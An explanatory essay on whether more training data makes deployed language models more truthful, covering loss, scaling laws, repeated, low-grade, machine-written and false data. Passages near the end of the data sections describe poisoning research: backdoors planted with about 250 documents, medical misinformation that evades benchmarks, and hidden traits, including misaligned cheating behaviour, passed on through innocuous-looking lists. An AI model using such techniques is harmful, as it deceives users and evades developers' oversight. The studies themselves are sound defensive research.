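# Training Loss, More Data and the Truthfulness of Deployed Language Models

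## Training loss and the argument that more data makes models more truthful

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers build one by running large amounts of text through a neural network and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. They measure this improvement with the training loss, an average penalty for assigning low probability to the piece that came next. The loss falls predictably as developers add data, enlarge the model and use more computing power. Many people infer from this that the models will also make fewer false statements.

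AI companies have drawn this inference themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), which announced what was then the company's largest model, attributes "reduced hallucinations and more reliability" to more compute and data, along with design changes. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published the same day, says more directly that scaling up unsupervised learning, which here means learning to predict raw text, "decreases hallucination rates". The inference from a falling loss to true answers to users' questions involves several steps, all of which must hold.

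### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy

Models read text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every position, the model spreads a total probability of 1 over its vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries in an early and much-cited set of OpenAI experiments. Suppose a web page contains the words "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar", and treat the name as a single token. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The loss is zero when the model gives a probability of 1 to the token that appears in the text, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

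The loss for a text of T tokens is the average of these penalties:

L = −(1/T) × [ln P(token 1) + ln P(token 2 | token 1) + … + ln P(token T | all earlier tokens)]

Statisticians call this quantity cross-entropy. It measures the model's prediction only against what the page contained. If the page had named the wrong city, predicting that city would have given the model a lower loss than predicting the right one.

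Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it expresses the same measure on another scale. For a two-token text with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the average loss is 1.50 and the perplexity is about 4.5, so the model did as well as if it had been choosing each time among four or five equally likely tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4. Loss and perplexity both depend on how the software splits text into tokens, so comparing two models means little unless both split it the same way.

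A model can lower its training loss by memorizing the training text, which doesn't help it predict new text. Developers therefore keep some text out of training and compute the same average loss on it, called the held-out or validation loss. If training loss keeps falling while held-out loss rises, the model is overfitting, meaning it is learning peculiarities of the training text that don't recur elsewhere. In large runs the two losses stay close, because the model sees most of its text only once, so the loss on each new batch is mostly measured on text it hasn't trained on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore used the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text.

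### From pretraining to deployment

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of next-token prediction on a huge body of text. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, since both patterns appear on the web.

Many developers now add a middle stage of training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that recent coding models such as GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next went through "midtraining" on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of software agents at work. It also reports that 500 billion such tokens raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by 3.8 points. The experiment changed both the amount and the kind of data, as often happens when developers add data.

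Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example instructions paired with good responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that the objective is still the log-probability of the next token, but only the tokens of the response count. Next comes training on preferences or rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank alternative responses, developers train a second network to predict the rankings, and they then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with that network. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes direct preference optimization, which takes less compute, skips the second network and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons.

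Current pipelines can be more elaborate. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trains separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trains a single model to imitate them all. Most companies publish little about the intermediate stages of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) is an exception. It reports on an open model family whose makers released the data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) for every stage, so outsiders can see what each stage changed.

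Deployment is the release of the finished model to users. The deployment distribution is the mix of questions, people and circumstances the model then encounters. A distribution shift is any difference between that mix and the data developers used to train or test the model.

### Accuracy, truthfulness and calibration

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong, when the researchers asked it for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's co-authors.

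If the chatbot had given the right date, the answer would have counted towards its task accuracy, the share of all questions in a test that a model answers correctly. Instead, it hallucinated, presenting a plausible but false statement as fact. (The term also covers unsupported statements, whether or not they are false.) It could also have abstained by saying that it did not know. Abstaining adds nothing to accuracy but is truthful, because truthfulness means only avoiding false statements. A chatbot that abstained on every question would be perfectly truthful but useless, with an accuracy of zero, so evaluations need both measures.

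A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are right. A model with no information about Kalai's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it gives each day of the year a probability of about 1 in 365. If it then states one of those days as fact, it will almost certainly be wrong. A system can therefore use well-calibrated confidence to decide when to abstain, but it may still guess.

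Comparing published hallucination rates requires some care because their denominators differ. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 incorrectly and abstains on the other 40, its hallucination rate is 20% of all questions, or 33% of the questions it attempted.

### Scaling laws

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) traces research on how errors fall with more data back to 1993. The turning point for language models came in 2020, when Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained a series of transformers, the network design that most language models still use, for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They varied model size from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and dataset size from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss on held-out text followed a power law in each quantity, so every doubling of either one cut the loss by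 the same percentage, as long as nothing else was limiting the model.

The fitted exponent for data was 0.095, so doubling the data multiplies the loss by 2^−0.095, a fall of only about 6%. Halving the loss through data alone would take roughly 1,500 times as much text. For model size the exponent was 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only 5%, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calculates that halving the loss would take about 10,000 times as many parameters. These laws were attractive because they were so regular that a developer could train a few cheap models, draw a straight line on logarithmic axes and predict the loss of an expensive model before paying for it.

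Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it to train a bigger model. With ten times the compute, the model should grow 5.5-fold and the data only 1.8-fold. The industry followed this advice, and by 2022 most of the largest models had been trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments using the same learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training steps shrink) for every run, which made the results of short runs on little data worse than they needed to be.

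To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every task. This work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and confirmed its guidance. Developers nonetheless train on far more data than the rule suggests. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). The ratio of 20 is best only for reaching the lowest loss with a fixed amount of training compute, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses,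 and a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards.

### What twice the data buys

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs is still the standard one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β the extra loss due to limited training data. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. At Chinchilla's size and data, the fitted constants (E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7, β = 0.2849) give a floor of 1.693, a size term of 0.085 and a data term of 0.142, for a loss of 1.921. Doubling the data to 2.8 trillion tokens multiplies the data term by 2^−0.2849, or 0.82, which lowers the loss to 1.895.

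Another 1.4 trillion tokens reduces the loss by about 0.025, or 1.3%. Perplexity falls from 6.83 to 6.65, and the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token rises from 14.6% to 15.0%. If the model stayed the same size, even unlimited data could reduce the loss by no more than 0.142, the size of the data term.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published chart, fitted the formula again, and found that the printed constants did not match the data. Part of the mismatch came from rounding. The original paper gave β as 0.28, and the missing digits shift the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from a software setting that stopped the fitting procedure too early, as the original team confirmed. The original fit implied an optimum of about 70 tokens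 per parameter, while the new fit implies about 20, which matches the ratio the team used for Chinchilla. The table compares the two fits for a model of 70 billion parameters, using the unrounded constants for the original.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Constants A and α | 406.4; 0.3392 | 482.01; 0.3478 |
| Constants B and β | 410.7; 0.2849 | 2085.43; 0.3658 |
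| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Loss at 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Loss at 2.8 trillion tokens | 1.895 | 1.957 |
| Gain from doubling the data | 0.025 (1.3%) | 0.017 (0.9%) |

The correction makes the gain from data even smaller as a percentage of the whole loss. But that percentage may be the wrong measure, since no model can get below the floor. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that distance from the floor might be more meaningful, and that a small decrease in it could represent a significant improvement in quality. Measured this way, the gain from doubling the data looks larger, at about 11% of the reducible loss under either set of constants.

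Neither fit deserves much trust far outside the range of its data, although the direction of the effect is far more certain than its size. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for alternative constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When these fits were extended to 300 times the largest training run, their estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. There is also no theory for choosing among them. Why cross-entropy should follow a power law remains unclear, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating any such law as a local empirical model.

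### The argument in five premises

The belief that more training data makes deployed models more truthful comes apart into five premises:

1. Training on more data lowers held-out loss.
2. Lower held-out loss raises task accuracy.
3. Higher task accuracy means fewer false statements.
4. These gains survive post-training.
5. They carry over to real use.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold. If each held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the rest, all five would hold together in about six cases out of ten (0.9^5 = 0.59). Premises that are only usually true therefore don't support the claim that more data *reliably* makes models more truthful.

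The claim that more data lowers held-out loss has the most evidence behind it, from the hundreds of training runs just described. It is also what we should expect, because a model needs many pages of text to see rare words, names and phrases often enough to learn them. But the evidence comes mostly from fresh text, which the developers had selected with some care. Kaplan and colleagues also found that returns diminish if the data grows while the model does not. Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that larger datasets would help only if their quality was high.

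Lower loss is thought to bring greater accuracy because knowledge helps a model predict text. A model that has learned Mongolia's capital will predict what follows "The capital of Mongolia is" better than one that has learned only that a city's name should come next. The classic supporting evidence is the comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla. Given the two models' sizes, the loss formula predicts a gap of only 0.03 to 0.05 between them, depending on the constants. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6% without worked examples, against Gopher's 29.5%. Hoffmann and colleagues took this to suggest that better modelling of the pretraining text can by itself greatly improve performance on that benchmark. Small differences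 in loss can evidently accompany large differences in accuracy, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because Chinchilla was also four times smaller and used a different training algorithm.

Earlier studies offer broader support. In them, models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, tended to get the same task scores when their pretraining loss was the same. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) summarizes that work but also reports many tasks on which the relationship between loss and score does not hold. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had left open whether lower loss leads to better task scores. The scaling laws they introduced describe average loss over all kinds of text, as *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) points out, and factual recall is only one part of that average.

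When a model answers every question on a test, each additional right answer replaces a wrong one, so higher accuracy means fewer false answers. GPT-4.5 came close to this case on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where OpenAI reported 62.5% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 37.1%, which together account for nearly all the questions. On PersonQA, a test about public facts concerning people, OpenAI reported that accuracy rose from 28% for the earlier GPT-4o to 78% for GPT-4.5, while the hallucination rate fell from 52% to 19%, though the document leaves the denominator of that rate unclear. But a model that sometimes abstains can become more accurate without giving fewer false answers if it starts guessing at questions it used to decline. OpenAI later listed as a misconception the idea that better accuracy will eliminate hallucinations, arguing that some real questions have no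 answer a model could find.

The gains could plausibly survive post-training. A model learns most of what it knows about the world in pretraining, from trillions of tokens, whereas the network that scores its responses in RLHF may learn from only thousands of human comparisons. So much less data seems likely to change how the model answers more than what it knows. *From Tokens To Agents* describes how the usual reinforcement-learning method also limits how much each update can change the model, so that training does not destroy its command of language. GPT-4.5 offers some encouragement, because OpenAI measured its improvements after post-training. But those improvements are weak evidence about data in particular, since OpenAI also changed the compute, the architecture and some of the post-training methods.

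The best early evidence for the last step, to real use, is again from 2020. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web, none of which matched the training set. The loss on each was higher than on text like the training set, but by a roughly constant amount, so models that improved on the familiar text also improved on the rest. If the same held for users' questions, a better laboratory score would mean a better chatbot everywhere, though its performance would stay a fixed amount below that score. But the experiment measured how well the models predicted finished documents, whereas users ask questions, often vague ones, about subjects that no test-maker thought to include. OpenAI conceded in the GPT-4.5 document that hallucination needed more study in fields its tests did not cover, such as chemistry.

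## When the added data is repeated, low-grade, machine-written or false

In the loss formula, the term for data depends only on the number of tokens, so a page of a chemistry textbook and a page of spam of the same length lower the predicted loss equally. Ignoring quality did little harm in experiments on fresh, fairly well-chosen text, but it is getting harder to find enough such text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) note in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered public collection of web text, has only 3.8 trillion. Developers who need more can repeat the text they have, accept lower-quality text or have another model write some, and some of what they add will be false.

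### Repeated text

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what extra epochs are worth. Their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, finished with a validation loss only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. To account for repetition, they replaced the token count D in the loss formula with an effective count:

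D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, training for four epochs is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much unique text, and sixteen epochs are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, with a limit of 16 times however many epochs are added.

In this formula, extra epochs can be useless but never harmful. In practice, they can cause overfitting and raise the held-out loss. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore kept the full token count and added a penalty. Its simplest form is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with parameters per unique token because a large model can memorize a small text more easily. They tested each formula's recommendation for 500 million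 unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute. The older formula's recommendation was a model of 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. A fuller version of the new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, which reached 17.7.

Better training methods can reduce the penalty. Lovelace and colleagues cut it by about 70% with much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorizing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a larger gain from combining such methods with ensembling, which pools the predictions of several separately trained models. It estimates that, at a scale of 200 million tokens, the combination needs about a fifth as much data to reach the same loss.

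Newer measurements confirm that a little repetition does almost no harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that tokens in a second epoch are worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh ones. But too many epochs can raise the loss. On a fixed body of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. It barely changed when the text grew in proportion to the model. In about a quarter of the runs where the researchers could make the comparison, repetition left the model with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text.

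The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that using a quarter as much mathematical text four times over raises the loss only slightly, while results on Wikipedia get sharply worse beyond two repetitions. Repeating an encyclopedia may therefore be a poor way to teach a model more facts.

In all these studies the researchers chose what to repeat, but web collections also contain accidental copies, and some pages recur far more often than others. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, imitated this by training models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unique and 10% came from a small repeated portion. When that portion was 0.1% of the data and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed like one half its size.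 Far fewer or far more repetitions did less damage. The researchers suspected that a model can't memorize a large portion seen a few times, and needs little capacity to memorize a tiny one seen constantly. They thought that in between, it can memorize the text but uses much of its capacity to do so.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, reran the experiment with training sets scaled to the size of the model. A tenth of the tokens were again repeats. The worst repetition count raised the loss by between 1.0% and 4.2%. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, this was equivalent to wasting a third of the training run for their largest model and about a fifth for their smallest. The largest had only 344 million parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial models.

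Developers remove exact copies before training, which helps, but translations and close paraphrases remain. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that these act increasingly like exact copies as models become more capable. A dataset that is varied enough for a small model may therefore be repetitive for a large one.

### Low-grade text

Raw web text includes menus, spam, machine-generated product listings and a lot of chatter. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured how much removing such text improves a model. They assembled 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and fixed the training recipe so that any difference between models would come from the data. The best method removed obvious junk and duplicates, then used a simple classifier to score the remaining pages by how closely they resembled helpful answers and explanations.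 The researchers kept the top 10% of these pages to form a dataset called DCLM-Baseline.

A model of 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens of this text answered 50.8% of MMLU's exam questions correctly. The same number of tokens from FineWeb-Edu, another filtered collection, gave 37.3%. Meta's Llama 2, at the same size, scored 45.8% after 2 trillion tokens, seven times as many, so the better text more than made up for the smaller amount. The gap between the two collections persisted with more data. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) cites scores for models of 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of each, 53.4% for the first collection and 42.9% for FineWeb-Edu. Filters are still improving. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports gains on eight common tests over randomly chosen web text, with models trained on 172 billion tokens.

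Mohri and colleagues argue that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter training data. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of many sizes on each for as long as training seemed to help. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the raw sample. Large models even benefited from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled at random, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still occurred near each other. The researchers suggest that a large model can handle bad text with parts of the network that don't interfere with the rest, while a small model lacks the room. This fits an earlier finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that junk data reduces how much knowledge a model can store.

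This is a weaker case against filtering than it first appears. The strictest filter left only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so the models had to reread that text far more often than the raw sample. Raw text did better partly because there was more of it. For the full 240-trillion-token archive, Mohri and colleagues estimate that one standard filter would stop helping at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, so developers have good reason to filter until training runs reach that scale.

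The data a model is trained on last may matter more than its training data overall. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, further trained four finished assistants on posts from Twitter/X. They defined junk as short, very popular posts, and compared it with long posts that nobody had liked or shared. When asked to reason step by step, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 57.2% of a set of school science questions after training on junk alone, 72.1% after training on the long posts, and 77.2% without either. In 84% of its failures after junk training, it had skipped the reasoning altogether.

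The model's lower scores seem to come more from a habit of answering briefly than from lost knowledge, since the gap was under five points when the researchers didn't ask for reasoning. The habit was hard to remove, and the model still scored 17.3 points below its original level after training on 50,000 examples of good answers. When the researchers instead chose junk by its content, such as conspiracy theories and clickbait, the damage was smaller, and it disappeared once a fifth of the posts were of better quality. These experiments trained a finished model on about 1.2 million tokens of tweets, which is very different from pretraining on trillions of mixed tokens.

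### Machine-written text

Language models now write a growing share of the web, and developers also generate training text on purpose. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case. They fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write the training set for the next model, and repeated the cycle. The models became worse at predicting real text, and their own writing drifted. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this process model collapse.

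Rare things disappear first because each generation of models learns from a finite sample. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain village, and a model that has learned every frequency perfectly writes a million new documents. The probability that none of them mentions the village is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or 37%, and later models trained on those documents would then have no way to learn about it. If the village survives, it could still vanish in the next round, and the probability that it has vanished after five rounds is about 73%. A subject found in one document in 10,000 would appear about 100 times in each round, so it faces almost no such risk. Real models are more likely to lose the village, because they don't reproduce frequencies perfectly and developers often set them to favour likely words.

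In another version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in every training set, and the decline was only slight. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new text on the web adds to the old text rather than replacing it. They trained small language models on children's stories over several generations. The loss rose when each generation's output replaced the previous training set, but not when they added it to all the earlier data.

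They also proved a version of this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. After n rounds of replacement, the error is n times what it was after the first fit. With accumulation, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times as large as after the first fit, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is therefore 10 times its initial size under replacement and about 1.55 times under accumulation.

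So collapse is avoidable, but the same result counts against the idea that more data always helps. After ten rounds of accumulation, the model has ten times as much data as it started with, but its error is 55% higher than at the start. Ten times as much real data would have cut the error to roughly a tenth. Developers can do better by checking or selecting a model's output before training on it, which neither team's basic set-up included. Without such checks, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, one model's factual errors become the next one's training data. Nobody has settled how much harm ordinary AI-written web pages do in practice. Mohri and colleagues leave the question open because their archive stops before 2023.

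### False text

A model can't tell a false sentence from a true one by its form. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced small amounts of pretraining text with medical misinformation. Replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased the model's harmful output by 4.8%. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on those tests would have had no warning.

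Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team that included Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In this case the behaviour was harmless, and the model produced gibberish. The number of documents needed stayed about the same even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest training set, those documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens.

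The experiment directly varied the amount of clean pretraining data, and the extra data gave no protection. However, gibberish is easier to teach than a convincing lie, and the models tested were much smaller than the largest commercial ones.

Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, at least in fine-tuning. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none that didn't. Training for longer on the original lists did not have this effect.

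Their explanation is that the first training set always combined the name with the task of listing numbers, so the model had no reason to connect German with the name. The ordinary lists showed the same task without Michael or the hidden influence, which left the name as the best clue. The effect extends to worse traits than German. In a test with examples of cheating on tasks, adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% under the prompt that had accompanied the cheating. The rate did not change under an ordinary prompt. A company that inspected the poisoned examples on their own, or tested the finished model only with ordinary prompts, could easily miss the problem.

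### Whether noise sets a floor under error

Mohsin and colleagues make a more general claim about false text. They state that

expected hallucination rate ≥ η × (1 − O(√(d/n)))

where η is the share of training examples that are wrong, d is the capacity of the model and n is the number of examples. As n grows, the part in brackets approaches 1. Even with unlimited data, then, the model would hallucinate at least as often as its training text is wrong, which they put at 2% to 3% for common web collections.

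A model does not generally reproduce the error rate of its training data, because independent errors cancel out. Suppose five web pages address each question, and each page has a 3% chance of being wrong. A model that gives the majority answer can be wrong only if at least three of the five pages are, which happens for about one question in 3,900. With more pages, the error rate falls towards zero. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) sets out the standard result for yes-or-no labels that flip at random with probability η, which is that the effective amount of data is multiplied by (1 − 2η)². Noise of 3% therefore has the same effect as losing about 12% of the data, and does not set a minimum error rate.

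They found the same pattern in small language models trained on 100 million to 10 billion tokens. In up to half of the training samples, they replaced half the tokens with random ones. The data term of the loss formula accounted well for the damage, and the floor E did not change. With their fitted constants, corrupting half the samples in a 10-billion-token training set adds about 0.05 to the loss, and doubling the data would almost exactly cancel that increase.

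Unlike random words, however, false claims on the web are often far from independent. Suppose all the false claims concern 5% of questions, and 60% of pages on those questions repeat the same mistake. Only 3% of all claims are false, but a model that follows the majority gets 5% of questions wrong. More pages from the same sources only make it more confident. The error floor is the share of questions on which most of the text is wrong, which can be lower or higher than η. Questions that involve widely believed falsehoods are the obvious candidates.

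The claim by Mohsin and colleagues does fit one other case, in which a model chooses its answers at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. Such a model will repeat a falsehood found on 3% of pages about 3% of the time. Developers can avoid this by having the model give its most probable answer.

There is some evidence on how often the majority is wrong. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to exam questions in four subjects, from astronomy to world religions, and used a language model to judge them. Pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least 12 to 1 in every subject. But those are averages over textbook questions, on which the web is probably fairly reliable.

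### Which kinds of damage appear in the loss

Held-out loss is an average, so it rises when damage affects many tokens, as it does with heavy repetition or random corruption. Training loss can hide the damage from repetition, because it can fall towards zero on the repeated text while the model gets worse at everything else. Held-out loss also reveals model collapse if people wrote the test text. If a developer takes the test text from a recent crawl, a growing share of predictable machine-written prose could lower the loss even as the model forgets rare facts, such as those about little-known villages.

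The loss can also understate the damage. In one experiment, Hernandez and colleagues trained models on data in which 3% of the tokens were repeats. The models' held-out loss matched that of models at most 15% smaller, but when copying a paragraph they had just read several times, some performed like models a third of their size. An assistant needs this copying ability to quote accurately from a user's document.

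*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that a common type of data filter improves scores on tasks without necessarily improving the prediction of high-quality text. A developer who judged the filter only by the model's loss on such text might reject it.

Falsehoods in the training data barely affect the average held-out loss. If misinformation about vaccines raised the loss by 1.0 on one in every 10,000 held-out tokens, the average would rise by 0.0001. Doubling the data for a model of Chinchilla's size lowers the average by about 0.02, or 200 times as much, so a developer who added good text and a little misinformation together would see only an improvement. A backdoor does not affect the loss on any passage without its trigger. If the held-out text repeats the same falsehoods as the training text, learning them lowers the loss, so more data can reduce held-out loss, as the first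 premise requires, while making the model less truthful.

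## How well lower loss predicts accuracy on tasks

The second premise is that if adding sound text lowers a model's held-out loss, the model will answer more questions correctly. This holds on many tasks when the new text is of the same kind as the old, but much less reliably when the kind of text changes.

### Models with equal loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 3 trillion tokens of the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They gave the models 12 tests of trivia, reading, common sense, exam knowledge and arithmetic. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether a small model had reached that loss with a lot of text or a large one with less. On ten of the tests, the rank correlation between loss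 and score was between −0.95 and −1, where −1 means that lower loss always went with a higher score.

The correlation was weaker on two sets of exam questions, at −0.80 for MMLU and −0.83 for its Chinese counterpart. MMLU questions have four answer choices, and every model scored about 25%, the same as guessing, until its loss fell to about 2.2 and its score began to climb. Two sets of arithmetic problems had the same threshold. A developer whose model's loss fell from 2.6 to 2.3 would therefore have seen steady gains on trivia but none on exams. On the exam questions, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct choice instead of counting right answers, so it wasn't just a side effect of the scoring.

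Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, fitted a formula to the relationship:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

L is the held-out loss, ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and the constants k and γ determine how far and how fast errors decline. In a simple special case, a task requires an exact answer of m tokens, and the model gives each correct token a probability of about e^(−L), so it gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−mL). At Chinchilla's scale, doubling the data lowers the loss by about 0.025, which multiplies the probability of getting a ten-token answer right by e^0.25, or about 1.28. This assumes that the loss on the answers falls as much as the average loss.

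To test the formula, they trained 104 models on three public text collections, varying model size and the amount of text. They fitted the formula to small runs and used it to predict the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took 20 times as much compute. The predicted average error over 17 tasks was within 3% of the true value on all three collections, and within 0.05% on one.

Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, which asks how a description of an event continues, they were off by between 26% and 82%, depending on the training text. If the true error rate were 30%, a prediction that was 82% off would be about 55% or 5%. Predictions of the average were probably more accurate because errors in opposite directions cancelled. That accuracy also depended heavily on a single model. When the researchers left the largest of their small runs out of the fit,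 the best prediction went from 0.05% off to 10.6% off.

### Tasks that do not follow the curve

Gadre and colleagues had run 46 tasks. They based their average on the 17 where at least one small model beat guessing by 10 percentage points. Lourie and colleagues went back to the full set and found that only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough for a formula of this kind to fit. On the remaining 28, scores did one of five things as the loss fell:

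- They got worse, which researchers call inverse scaling.
- They changed direction partway (nonmonotonic scaling).
- They improved, but with a wide scatter (noisy scaling).
- They showed no pattern (trendless scaling).
- They stayed flat and then rose suddenly (breakthrough scaling).

The 39% includes only tasks with predictable improvement, so the share with any improvement is higher. Tasks where accuracy rises suddenly still support the premise once the loss is low enough, as MMLU did for Du and colleagues. Tasks with no trend may have been too hard for the models, which had at most 6.9 billion parameters. Inverse scaling is the real counterexample, because wrong answers increase as loss falls, and researchers have also seen it on some tests of truthfulness.

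Some of the irregularity came from the way researchers ran the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from another project that had trained on some of the same collections. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one project but improved cleanly in the other, which used a version with more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no apparent trend in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The researchers excluded one task because an early version of the testing software marked the wrong answers as correct.

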